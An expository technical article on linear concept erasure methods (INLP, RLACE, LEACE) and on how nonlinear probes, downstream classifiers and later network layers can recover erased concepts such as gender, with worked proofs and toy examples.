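# Recovery of linearly erased concepts by nonlinear probes and downstream layers

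## What linear concept erasure does and what counts as recovery

Linear concept erasure is a set of methods for editing the internal vectors of a neural network so that no linear model can predict a chosen concept from them. The concept might be the gender of the person a text describes, or whether a word is a noun or a verb. The edit is usually a projection, which removes the vectors' components along a few directions, and it doesn't require retraining the network.

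Linear concept erasure's guarantee covers only linear predictors. Small nonlinear classifiers and the network's remaining layers can often still recover the concept. How much this matters depends on what the erasure removed and what uses the vectors afterwards.

### Representations, concepts and probes

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers called activations, which is the input's *representation* at that layer. The base version of BERT, a 2018 language model used in many erasure experiments, computes 768 numbers for every word or word fragment at each layer. A *concept*, written $Z$, is any property of the input for which someone has labels.

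*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the usual way to test whether a representation carries a concept. The experimenter runs the network on labelled inputs, keeps the vectors from one layer, and trains a separate classifier, the *probe*, to predict the label from the vector. The network stays fixed. The probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. The most common one is the *majority baseline*, the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent class.

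A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and classifies the vector by whether the total $w^\top x + b$ is above zero. Its decision boundary is flat, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Logistic regression turns the same total into a probability, and softmax regression extends this to more than two classes by computing one total per class. Both are called *log-linear models*.

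A multilayer perceptron (MLP) puts a layer of hidden units between the vector and the decision. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the vector's entries, and a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces that sum with zero if it is negative. The final score is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs.

A toy example shows why the extra layer helps. Suppose the representation is a single number $x$, which is always 0 for group A, −1 for half of group B and +1 for the other half. No single cut-off separates the groups. Given enough data, logistic regression gives $x$ a weight of zero, because both groups have the same average. But two ReLU units, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$, add up to $|x|$, and a cut-off at one half on $|x|$ separates the groups perfectly.

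### Why researchers erase concepts

One motive for erasing a concept is fairness. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of hiring and loan decisions, which should not depend on the applicant's race, gender or age. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) found that editing the input to remove words that reveal such traits is not enough.

Their dataset, also called Bias in Bios, has become a standard testbed for erasure. It holds 397,340 short English biographies from the Common Crawl archive of web pages, each labeled with one of 28 occupations and a binary gender that De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred from the pronouns. The occupations vary widely in size, with 118,400 professors but 1,406 rappers. A typical entry opens with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", and the classifier predicts the occupation from only the text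 after that sentence. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured bias by the gap in true positive rates. For nurses, this is the share of female nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses, minus the same share among male nurses. With a simple bag-of-words classifier, an occupation's gap correlated at 0.85 with its percentage of women. After they deleted first names, pronouns and titles like "Mrs", the correlation was still 0.74.

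Linear concept erasure changes the vectors that represent a text, not the text itself. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) describe the usual pipeline, which computes a BERT representation of each biography, erases gender from it, and then trains a log-linear classifier on the result to predict occupation. The hope is that removing linearly readable gender information will make the classifier's predictions oblivious to gender.

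The other motive for erasure is to find out what a network relies on. A successful probe shows that information is present in the representation, but not whether the network uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed erasing the concept and measuring whether the network gets worse at its task. When they erased coarse part-of-speech tags from BERT's final representations, its accuracy at predicting words that were visible in the input fell from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%, so the loss of dimensions alone does not explain the drop. A linear probe also detected the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 59.3%, yet erasing that information very slightly improved word prediction. More recently, *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark of methods for explaining language models, uses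 erasure to estimate how far a symptom influences a model's disease predictions.

Both motives assume that if no linear probe can read the concept, nothing downstream can use it. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) argue in *LEACE* that a network cannot use a concept if no predictor in some family beats a constant guess, provided that the family is expressive enough relative to the network. Linear predictors are a much smaller family than the functions a deep network can compute.

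### INLP, RLACE and LEACE

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method from *Null It Out*, trains a linear probe for the concept and then projects every vector onto the probe's nullspace, the set of directions to which the probe gives no weight. That probe can no longer predict the concept, but a new one can often predict it from other directions, so INLP repeats the two steps until no new probe beats the majority baseline. For a binary concept, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 300 rounds to erase gender from BERT's representations of the biographies.

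*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLACE, which fixes the number of dimensions to remove in advance. It then looks for the projection that makes the best log-linear predictor of the concept perform as poorly as possible, alternating between gradient steps that improve the predictor and steps that improve the projection. On the biographies, removing one dimension was enough, while INLP had to remove about 100.

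RLACE hid gender from linear probes with less loss of occupation accuracy than INLP. With BERT's weights frozen, a linear probe predicted gender from the biographies with 99.3% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 53.5%. One round of INLP lowered this only to 99.0%, while a one-dimensional RLACE projection lowered it to 52.5% and reduced occupation accuracy from 79.1% to 78.9%. A hundred rounds of INLP also hid gender from linear probes, but occupation accuracy fell to 71.9%.

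LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the search with a formula. From a sample of vectors and labels it computes which directions correlate with the concept, and it removes exactly those, with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the centred vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part that correlates with the labels, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling before the subtraction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction for a binary concept.

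The difference between INLP and LEACE grows with the number of classes. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. Each round of INLP can remove one dimension per tag, so 20 rounds cut the rank (the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary) by 360, nearly half of BERT's 768 dimensions. A linear probe could still beat the majority baseline. LEACE cut the rank by only 17, one less than the number of tags, because a word that carries none of the first 17 tags must carry the eighteenth. This difference matters when erasure is used to test what a network relies on. If BERT performs worse after losing 360 dimensions, it is hard to say that the loss of part-of-speech information was the reason.

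The older method has not disappeared. *MANCE* (2026), which proposes a new eraser, uses both INLP and LEACE as comparison methods.

### Three ways to recover an erased concept

*Recovery by a nonlinear probe* is the simplest case. The experimenter freezes the erased vectors, trains a new nonlinear classifier to predict the concept's labels from them, and measures its accuracy on held-out examples. The probe can be small. In the RLACE experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues used an MLP with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. Evaluations of erasers now commonly include this test. For example, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) reports a ReLU probe's result as "non-linear leakage", separately from linear leakage.

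*Recovery through a downstream classifier* doesn't require a nonlinear probe. In the pipeline that Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell studied, a softmax classifier learns to predict occupations from gender-erased biography vectors. The experimenter then trains a second model to guess gender from the predicted occupation alone. Both models are log-linear, but the step between them is nonlinear because it keeps only the highest-scoring class. The occupation classifier may never have seen a gender label, so this case is closest to the worry about hiring software.

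In *recovery by later layers*, the network's own weights bring an erased concept back into linear form, and the probe only detects the change. The experimenter erases the concept at a middle layer and lets the network continue from the edited vectors. A linear probe at the edited layer performs near chance, but the next layers apply nonlinear functions, and a linear probe placed after them may succeed again. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), linear probes recovered the background of a picture within two layers of a LEACE edit to DINOv2, an image network that was allowed to train further. Belrose and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and fitted LEACE anew at each successive layer, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*.

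Which kind of recovery matters depends on why the concept was erased. For amnesic probing, recovery by later layers matters most, because if those layers can restore the concept, an unchanged output is no evidence that the network did without it. For a company that applies one linear classifier to the erased vectors, the concern is the classifier's outputs. A nonlinear probe that recovers the concept shows that the information is still in the vectors, but this alone doesn't settle either question, because the probe may compute something that no part of the system computes.

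### What recovery cannot do

That last claim follows from the *data-processing inequality*, a basic result of information theory. In words: a function of the erased vector alone cannot contain more information about the concept than the erased vector does. If $\tilde{X}$ is the erased vector and $f$ is any function, then

$$I(f(\tilde{X}); Z) \le I(\tilde{X}; Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other when there is no limit on how cleverly one may compute. A probe, a softmax classifier and a stack of later layers are all functions in this sense. Whatever they recover was never removed.

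A linear probe can fail at one layer and succeed two layers later without violating the inequality. The inequality concerns all the information in a vector, in any form, while a linear probe measures only the part that a linear predictor can extract. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell stress that the inequality does not in general hold for this restricted quantity. In the toy case with groups of equal size, $x$ and $|x|$ each carry one full bit about group membership, so taking the absolute value adds no information. But measured by its prediction loss, a logistic regression extracts nothing from $x$ and can get arbitrarily close to the whole bit from $|x|$.

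Applying the inequality in practice requires two conditions. First, accuracy must be measured on held-out examples, because a flexible probe can memorise its training labels and then appear to find a concept that the vectors do not contain. Second, the erased vector must be the function's only source of information. In a network, information can bypass the edit through a connection that skips the edited layer or through another word's vector that the experimenter left unedited. A later layer that picks up the concept this way has not recovered it from the erased representation, so its success is not evidence about what the eraser left behind.

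## Two definitions of linear guardedness and where they differ

Whether a linear model can predict a concept depends on whether its predictions are scored by loss or accuracy. Loss reflects the model's confidence, while accuracy counts only right and wrong answers. Linear erasers guarantee that no linear model achieves a better loss than a constant guess, but they do not guarantee the same for accuracy. In extreme cases, a linear classifier is right almost every time on vectors from which logistic regression learns nothing.

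### V-information

Mutual information is a poor measure of linear erasure because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate this with intercepted encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't break the cipher.

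Xu and colleagues therefore restrict the observer to a chosen set of predictors, the *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$. Each predictor $f$ takes a vector $x$ and returns a probability for every possible label. Its loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, and the average of this is the *cross-entropy*. The lowest cross-entropy that the family can reach is

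$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Z)\big]$$

Write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ for the lowest cross-entropy without access to the vector. *V-information* is the difference between the two:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)}_{\text{without the vector}} - \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \mid X)}_{\text{with the vector}}$$

The family must allow its predictors to ignore the vector, which ensures that V-information is never negative. Logistic regression meets this condition because its weights can all be zero. For log-linear models, $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$ is the ordinary entropy of the labels, which is one bit for two equally common classes. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information, which is an upper bound on what log-linear models can extract.

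### Guardedness as a limit on loss

In their paper on log-linear guardedness, Ravfogel and colleagues use this quantity to define successful erasure. An erasing function $h$ *ε-guards* the representation against the concept if

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon$$

The definition in *LEACE* has no $\varepsilon$ and includes more losses. It covers linear predictors $\eta(x) = b + Wx$, which return one score per class, and every non-negative loss that is *convex* in those scores. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two score vectors is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are convex. A representation *linearly guards* the concept if, for every such loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. For cross-entropy alone, this means the V-information is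 exactly zero.

The central theorem of *LEACE* is that a representation linearly guards the concept in this sense if and only if every class has the same mean vector, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = j] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for each class $j$.

The proof that equal means are enough rests on Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average. For any linear predictor $\eta$ and convex loss $\mathcal{L}$,

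$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), Z)] &= \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\eta(X), Z) \mid Z]\big] \\
&\ge \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(\mathbb{E}[\eta(X) \mid Z], Z)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z], Z)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X], Z)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line applies Jensen's inequality within each class. The third uses the linearity of $\eta$, and the fourth uses the equality of the means. The last expression is the loss of a predictor that always returns $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X]$. So for every linear predictor, there is a constant predictor whose loss is no higher.

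The reverse is easiest to see for a binary concept. Let $p$ be the share of inputs with $Z = 1$. The best constant guess gives every input the probability $p$, which is a logistic regression with all its weights at zero. At that point, the gradient of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)X] = -\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z)$$

If the covariance is not zero, moving the weights slightly in its direction lowers the loss, so logistic regression beats the constant. *LEACE* gives a general proof for any number of classes. It follows that if the best logistic or softmax regression does no better than a constant, no linear predictor can do better than a constant under any other convex loss, including the hinge loss used by support vector machines.

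Equal means and zero covariance are the same condition. Let $Z_j$ be 1 for inputs in class $j$ and 0 for all others. Then for each coordinate $X_i$ of the representation,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z = j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\big)$$

which is zero exactly when class $j$ has the average value of $X_i$. An eraser of the form $r(x) = Px + b$ therefore succeeds if and only if $P$ maps every column of the covariance matrix between $X$ and $Z$ to zero.

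Many erasers meet this condition, including the older method of mean projection, which removes the direction that joins the two class means, but they differ in how much else they change. In an example from *LEACE*, the concept $Z$ and the first coordinate $X_1$ are independent coin flips with values −1 and +1, and the second coordinate is their sum, $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. Setting $X_2$ to zero gives a mean squared change of 2, while replacing $X_2$ with $X_1$ gives a mean squared change of 1. Both leave the two classes with equal means, and LEACE makes the second change.

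### Accuracy-based guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that low V-information does not by itself imply low accuracy. Their example is a log-linear model on balanced data that always gives the correct label a probability of $\frac{1}{2} + \Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.01$, the model classifies every input correctly, but its cross-entropy is about 0.971 bits, only 0.029 bits better than a constant guess.

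They therefore add a second definition, in which the best accuracy in the family takes the place of the lowest loss:

$$I^{A}_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z) = \sup_{q \in \mathcal{V}} P\big(\arg\max_{z} q(z \mid X) = Z\big) - \max_{z} P(Z = z)$$

The subtracted term is the majority baseline. A representation is ε-guarded in this accuracy-based sense if the difference is below $\varepsilon$.

The example with $\frac{1}{2} + \Delta$ works only if the family excludes confident predictors. V-information depends on the best predictor in the family. If a log-linear model is always right by a small margin, multiplying its weights and constant by ever larger numbers brings its loss toward zero, so the V-information is the full bit. The example holds for the simplified family in which Ravfogel and colleagues prove some of their results, where every predicted probability is either $\delta$ or $1 - \delta$,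 provided that $\delta$ is close to one half. For ordinary logistic regression, the two definitions differ in another way.

### Equal means with 90% accuracy

Suppose two classes are equally common and the representation is a single number. Class 0 has the value −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 with probability 0.1. Class 1 has the value +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. Both means are zero, since $0.9 \times 1 = 0.1 \times 9$. By the theorem, logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess, and the V-information is zero. But a threshold at zero that assigns positive values to class 1 and negative values to class 0 is right 90% of the time.

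The table shows why logistic regression doesn't use this cut-off. It gives the cross-entropy loss at different weights, in natural-log units, with the constant term $b$ set to zero.

| Weight on $x$ | Loss on typical points (90%) | Loss on outliers (10%) | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 1.241 | 0.704 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.313 | 9.000 | 1.182 | 90% |

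A positive weight helps with nine out of ten points, but the tenth is nine times as far out on the wrong side, and its loss grows with that distance. Accuracy counts each mistake once, no matter how far the point is from the cut-off. The number of mistakes is not a convex function of the score, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply and the proof doesn't extend to accuracy.

Rarer and more distant outliers raise the accuracy further. If a share $p$ of each class are outliers at a distance of $(1-p)/p$ from zero, both means remain zero and the cut-off classifies correctly with probability $1 - p$. With 1% outliers at a distance of 99, the accuracy is 99%, and with 0.1% at a distance of 999, it is 99.9%. The accuracy can approach 100% but never reach it, because if the score were above zero for all of class 1 and below zero for all of class 0, the class means would differ.

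Accuracies this high require unusual data. At 90% accuracy the outliers lie three standard deviations from the mean, at 99% about ten, and at 99.9% about 32. If both classes are equally common and symmetric around their shared mean, no cut-off can exceed 75% accuracy, because any cut-off misclassifies at least half of one class. The toy case with group A at 0 and group B at −1 or +1 reaches this limit with a cut-off at one half.

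An ordinary linear probe would not find these cut-offs, since logistic regression and support vector machines both minimise convex losses. An attacker could search for the cut-off with the fewest mistakes, which is easy in one dimension but hard in 768. A classifier trained for another task could also place its boundary at one of these cut-offs, even if nobody was looking for the concept.

### How strong the accuracy condition is

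On balanced data, exact accuracy-based guardedness is a much stricter condition than equal class means. If no linear classifier is right more than half the time, then the same share of each class must lie above any cut-off along any direction. Otherwise, that cut-off, or the same one with its labels swapped, would beat 50%. The two classes therefore have the same distribution along every direction, and by the Cramér–Wold theorem, their full distributions are identical. The representation then contains no information about the concept, so nonlinear probes can't beat 50% either.

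Therefore, if a nonlinear probe can beat chance on a balanced binary concept, some linear threshold classifier can too, though perhaps only slightly. So an eraser that leaves nonlinear information behind cannot satisfy the accuracy condition exactly.

Neither definition implies the other, and with unbalanced classes the accuracy condition can be the easier one to meet. Suppose class 1 makes up 20% of the inputs, and the representation is a number $x$ that is 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the rest. Every member of class 1 has $x = 1$, but they make up only 40% of the inputs with that value. Class 0 is therefore the better guess for either value of $x$, and no classifier beats the 80% majority baseline. But the mean of $x$ is 1 for class 1 and 0.375 for class 0, and logistic regression can remove about 0.24 of the 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the class.

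### What "statistical parity" means in LEACE

*LEACE* also lists equal means as equivalent to the condition that every linear classifier "exhibits statistical parity" with respect to the concept. In fairness research, statistical parity usually concerns decisions. For example, a hiring tool satisfies it if it recommends the same share of men as of women.

Appendix C of *LEACE* instead defines parity for a function $f$ as $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Z = z] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ and proves it for the linear score $f(x) = b + Wx$. If the mean of $X$ is the same in every group, the average score is therefore the same too, but the share scoring above a cut-off can still differ between groups.

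The two differ in the outlier example. The score $f(x) = x$ averages zero in both classes, as the theorem requires, but the decision rule $x > 0$ gives a positive result for 90% of class 1 and 10% of class 0. Average predicted probabilities also differ between the classes, because the logistic function that produces them is nonlinear. With a weight of 1, the average predicted probability of class 1 is 0.66 in class 1 and 0.34 in class 0. The theorem is correct for scores, but it does not guarantee equal treatment when a company acts on yes-or-no decisions.

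Equal class means also do not guarantee that every linear score has a chance-level AUROC, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes. AUROC is the probability that a random member of class 1 scores higher than a random member of class 0, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. In the outlier example, the score $f(x) = x$ has an AUROC of 0.81. A logistic regression fitted to the same distribution would get exactly 0.5, because its best weight is zero and it gives every input the same score.

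### Fitted data and held-out data

The equal-means theorem applies to any distribution whose class means are equal. LEACE is fitted to a finite sample, so it makes the class means equal in that sample but only approximately equal in new data. Ravfogel and colleagues define a separate *empirical guardedness* for finite datasets and leave its exact bounds to future work.

Xu and colleagues do bound the gap between the V-information in a sample of $N$ examples and its true value. If every predictor's log-probabilities lie between $-B$ and $B$, then with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$,

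$$\big|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\big| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $\delta$ sets the confidence level, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well the family can fit random noise. Both terms typically shrink like $1/\sqrt{N}$, but the bound is loose. With $B = 5$, 10,000 examples and 90% confidence, the second term alone is 0.24 in natural-log units, about a third of the uncertainty in a balanced binary concept. The bound also assumes that the representation was fixed before sampling, so it does not directly cover an eraser fitted to the sample.

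*Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a more specific estimate for LEACE. After rescaling so that all directions vary equally, the squared distance that remains between the class means in new data is proportional to $d/n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $n$ is the size of the fitting sample, so four times as much fitting data halves the distance. The distance grows with $d$ because each coordinate of an estimated mean has a small random error, and these errors add up over the dimensions.

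The same work measured the effect on CelebA, a collection of face photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling". The researchers applied LEACE to 768-dimensional vectors from four image networks and put all of each person's photographs in the same split. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. This result does not measure how well the erasure works on new faces, because LEACE guarantees it on the fitting data. Linear probes trained on other erased photographs and tested on new people averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network. A nonlinear probe's held-out score should therefore be compared with a held-out linear probe's, since part of any success above chance may come from linear information that the eraser missed.

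RLACE leaves similar leakage. On held-out biographies from Bias in Bios, Ravfogel and colleagues found that log-linear models scored at most 2% above majority accuracy after erasure. They attribute this leakage to imperfect generalisation. Some of it may also come from an incomplete gradient search.

Fitting on more data does not help if a later user looks at only part of the population, because means can be equal overall but unequal within subgroups. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows this in a test on chest X-rays, where the concept was whether the patient had a chest tube. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. Part of the average difference between images with and without a tube therefore comes from the collapsed lungs, and the rest remains among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE makes the sum of these two parts zero. If the vectors still carry linear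 information about the diagnosis, the first part is not zero, and the second must cancel it.

To check this, the researchers fitted LEACE on the same vectors they then attacked, so that the overall means were exactly equal. A logistic regression that was also given the diagnosis still detected chest tubes, with an AUROC of 0.564 in one diagnosis group and 0.530 in the other.

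## Binary and multiclass classifiers trained on erased representations

Even a linear classifier trained on erased vectors without concept labels can reveal the concept through its decisions. If it chooses between two labels, its decisions predict the concept no better than the best linear cut-off on the erased vectors. But with three or more labels, they can reveal the concept completely, even when no linear model achieves a lower loss than a constant guess.

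### The assumption that a linear classifier is blind to the concept

Early work on linear erasure assumed that a linear classifier trained on erased vectors could not predict the concept. Ravfogel and colleagues name four papers that relied on this assumption, explicitly or implicitly, including *Null It Out*, *Amnesic Probing* and the paper that introduced RLACE. The argument was that a linear layer applied after the erasure cannot recover information that no linear predictor can recover. A language model's last step is such a layer, since it multiplies the final vector by a weight matrix to get one score for each word in the vocabulary.

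This is correct for the scores $\Theta^\top x + \phi$. A log-linear model given these scores as input would still compute a linear function of $x$, so it could not beat a constant guess either.

But a classifier usually outputs a label, which is the class with the highest score:

$$\hat{Y} = \arg\max_{y}\,(\Theta^\top x + \phi)_y$$

Ravfogel and colleagues point out that the argument fails because picking the highest score is not a linear operation. They then ask how well a second log-linear model, here called the *concept model*, can predict the concept $Z$ from the label $\hat{Y}$ alone.

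### Four clusters with equal means

Suppose the erased vectors have two coordinates and form four equally common clusters at $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The concept is 1 if the coordinates have the same sign and 0 if they differ in sign. Each class has two clusters at opposite points, so both class means are $(0,0)$. By the equal-means theorem, no linear predictor beats a constant guess under any convex loss. LEACE would leave these vectors unchanged because they are already uncorrelated with the concept.

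Now suppose a company trains a binary classifier on these vectors, and the classifier approves an input if $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. It approves only the cluster at $(1,1)$, so the signs agree for every approved input. The signs differ in two of the three rejected clusters, so the better guess for a rejected input is that they differ. Guessing this way is right for three of the four clusters, or 75% of inputs.

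Before the decision, the uncertainty about the concept is one bit. A rejection, which happens three quarters of the time, leaves 0.918 bits, and an approval leaves none. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.689 bits, so the decision provides 0.311 bits of information about the concept. The concept model can extract all of this because the decision has only two possible values, and logistic regression can fit any probability to each. Its V-information about the concept therefore rises from zero with the vectors as input to 0.31 bits with a label computed from them.

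No other binary linear classifier can exceed 75% accuracy. To classify all four clusters correctly, a line would have to separate the two agreeing clusters from the two differing ones. This is impossible because the midpoint of each pair is the origin, which cannot be on both sides of the line.

### Why two threshold classifiers collapse into one

Theorem 3.2 of Ravfogel and colleagues seems to contradict this example. It states that if a representation is guarded, the decisions of a binary classifier trained on it cannot leak the concept:

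$$I_{\mathcal{V}^{\delta}}(h(X) \to Z) < \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I_{\mathcal{V}^{\delta}}(\hat{Y} \to Z) < \varepsilon$$

The theorem assumes that the concept and the task each have two values, that the downstream classifier makes hard decisions from a linear score, and that no input lies exactly on the classifier's decision boundary. Its most important assumption is that the information in both the vectors and the labels is measured with the family $\mathcal{V}^{\delta}$ of *discretised* log-linear models, which can output only two probabilities, $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

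The proof shows that the downstream classifier and the concept model together amount to a single classifier from the same family:

1. The downstream classifier outputs 1 if $\theta^\top x + \phi > 0$ and 0 otherwise.
2. The concept model sees only this label, so it can give at most two different answers, one for each label.
3. Discretisation turns each answer into $\delta$ or $1-\delta$.
4. If the two answers are now the same, a model with all its weights at zero gives that answer too.
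5. If they differ, the answer changes exactly where $\theta^\top x + \phi$ changes sign. A single discretised model with that boundary, reversed if necessary, gives the same answers directly from $x$.

Some model in the family therefore does as well with the vector as the concept model does with the label. Hence $I_{\mathcal{V}^{\delta}}(h(X) \to Z) \ge I_{\mathcal{V}^{\delta}}(\hat{Y} \to Z)$, which proves the theorem.

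The last step fails for ordinary logistic regression. In the four-cluster example, the best concept model gives "agree" a probability of 1 after an approval and one third after a rejection. To match these probabilities from the vectors, a logistic regression would need to output one third at three clusters and nearly 1 at the fourth. It can't, because its output changes steadily along any direction in which its weights are nonzero.

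Discretisation also changes what V-information measures. If a model can only say $\delta$ or $1-\delta$, its loss depends only on how often it is right. A model with accuracy $a$ has the loss $-a\log\delta - (1-a)\log(1-\delta)$, so for $\delta$ above one half,

$$I_{\mathcal{V}^{\delta}}(X \to Z) = I^{A}_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Z)\,\log\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

where $I^{A}_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the best linear accuracy minus the majority baseline. Theorem 3.2 is therefore a statement about accuracy, although its notation is that of information. With $\delta = 0.75$, the four clusters carry $0.25 \times \log_2 3 \approx 0.40$ bits in this sense, both before and after the binary decision. The theorem holds, but its premise is not met for any small $\varepsilon$.

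Equal class means are therefore not enough to protect the concept from a binary classifier. They guarantee zero ordinary V-information, but the theorem requires the best linear accuracy to be close to the baseline.

### A bound on the difference between groups

Proposition 4.4 of the same paper states its accuracy condition openly. It concerns the *independence gap*, which compares how often the two concept groups receive each label:

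$$\mathrm{GAP} = \sum_{y}\,\big|P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=0) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=1)\big|$$

A gap of zero means that decisions satisfy statistical parity, also called demographic parity. For a binary task, the largest possible gap is 2. By the proposition, if the two concept groups are equally common and the representation is ε-guarded in the accuracy-based sense, the gap of any binary linear classifier is at most $4\varepsilon$.

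The proof takes a few lines. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the shares of the two groups that receive label 1. Use the label itself as a guess about the concept. With balanced groups, this guess is right with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} r_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r_0) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 - r_0)$$

The guess is a linear threshold rule on the erased vector, so its accuracy is below $\tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$. The same bound holds for the reversed guess, so $|r_1 - r_0|$ is below $2\varepsilon$. Both labels contribute this difference, so the gap is below $4\varepsilon$.

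The four clusters show that the bound cannot be improved. The company approves half of the group with agreeing signs and nobody from the other group, so the gap is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. The best linear accuracy is 75%, which is 0.25 above the baseline, and $4 \times 0.25 = 1$, which equals the gap.

The groups must be balanced overall, but they need not be balanced within each task label. For example, nurses may be mostly women and surgeons mostly men, as long as women and men are equally common in the whole dataset. Without overall balance, the bound can fail badly. In the unbalanced example from the previous section, accuracy-based guardedness is exact because no classifier beats the 80% majority baseline. But a cut-off between $x=0$ and $x=1$ selects every member of the smaller group and 37.5% of the larger one, which gives a gap of 1.25.

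In practice, $\varepsilon$ is hard to know because it depends on the best linear cut-off in hundreds of dimensions. A cut-off can separate the groups even in ordinary data. Suppose a classifier's scores are normally distributed with the same mean for women and men, but with a standard deviation of 2 for women and 1 for men. A company that selects everyone scoring more than 2 above the mean selects 15.9% of the women and 2.3% of the men.

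A company with one finished binary classifier doesn't need the bound, because it can compare the two groups' selection rates. The bound matters more to someone who releases erased vectors and doesn't know what classifiers others will train on them.

### Three labels are enough to reveal the concept

A three-class softmax classifier can fully reveal the concept in the four-cluster example. One such classifier gives the class "high" the score $x_1+x_2-1$, "middle" the score $0$ and "low" the score $-x_1-x_2-1$.

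| Cluster | Signs | Score for high | Score for middle | Score for low | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | agree | 1 | 0 | −3 | high |
| $(-1,-1)$ | agree | −3 | 0 | 1 | low |
| $(1,-1)$ | differ | −1 | 0 | −1 | middle |
| $(-1,1)$ | differ | −1 | 0 | −1 | middle |

The average scores are −1, 0 and −1 in both groups, as the equal-means theorem requires. But the signs differ when the label is "middle" and agree when it is "high" or "low". A concept model with a separate weight for each label can therefore always predict correctly by using positive weights for "high" and "low" and a negative weight for "middle". As these weights grow in magnitude, the information it extracts gets arbitrarily close to the full bit.

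Ravfogel and colleagues use a version with four classes, one for each quadrant. The weight vectors are $\alpha(1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,-1)$ and $\alpha(1,-1)$ for some positive $\alpha$, so the class with the highest score at each point is the one for its quadrant. If $\alpha$ is large, the softmax probability of that class is close to 1.

Theorem 3.4 generalises the construction. It starts with several planes through the origin, with normal vectors $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, which divide the space into regions. If all the points in a region always have the same concept value, the authors call the data a *K-Voronoi distribution*. The theorem states that for such data, however well an eraser has guarded them against log-linear models, and for every $\eta > 0$, there is a $K$-class log-linear model whose labels satisfy

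$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\hat{Y} \to Z) > 1 - \eta$$

One bit is the most that anything can reveal about a balanced binary concept, so the model recovers essentially everything.

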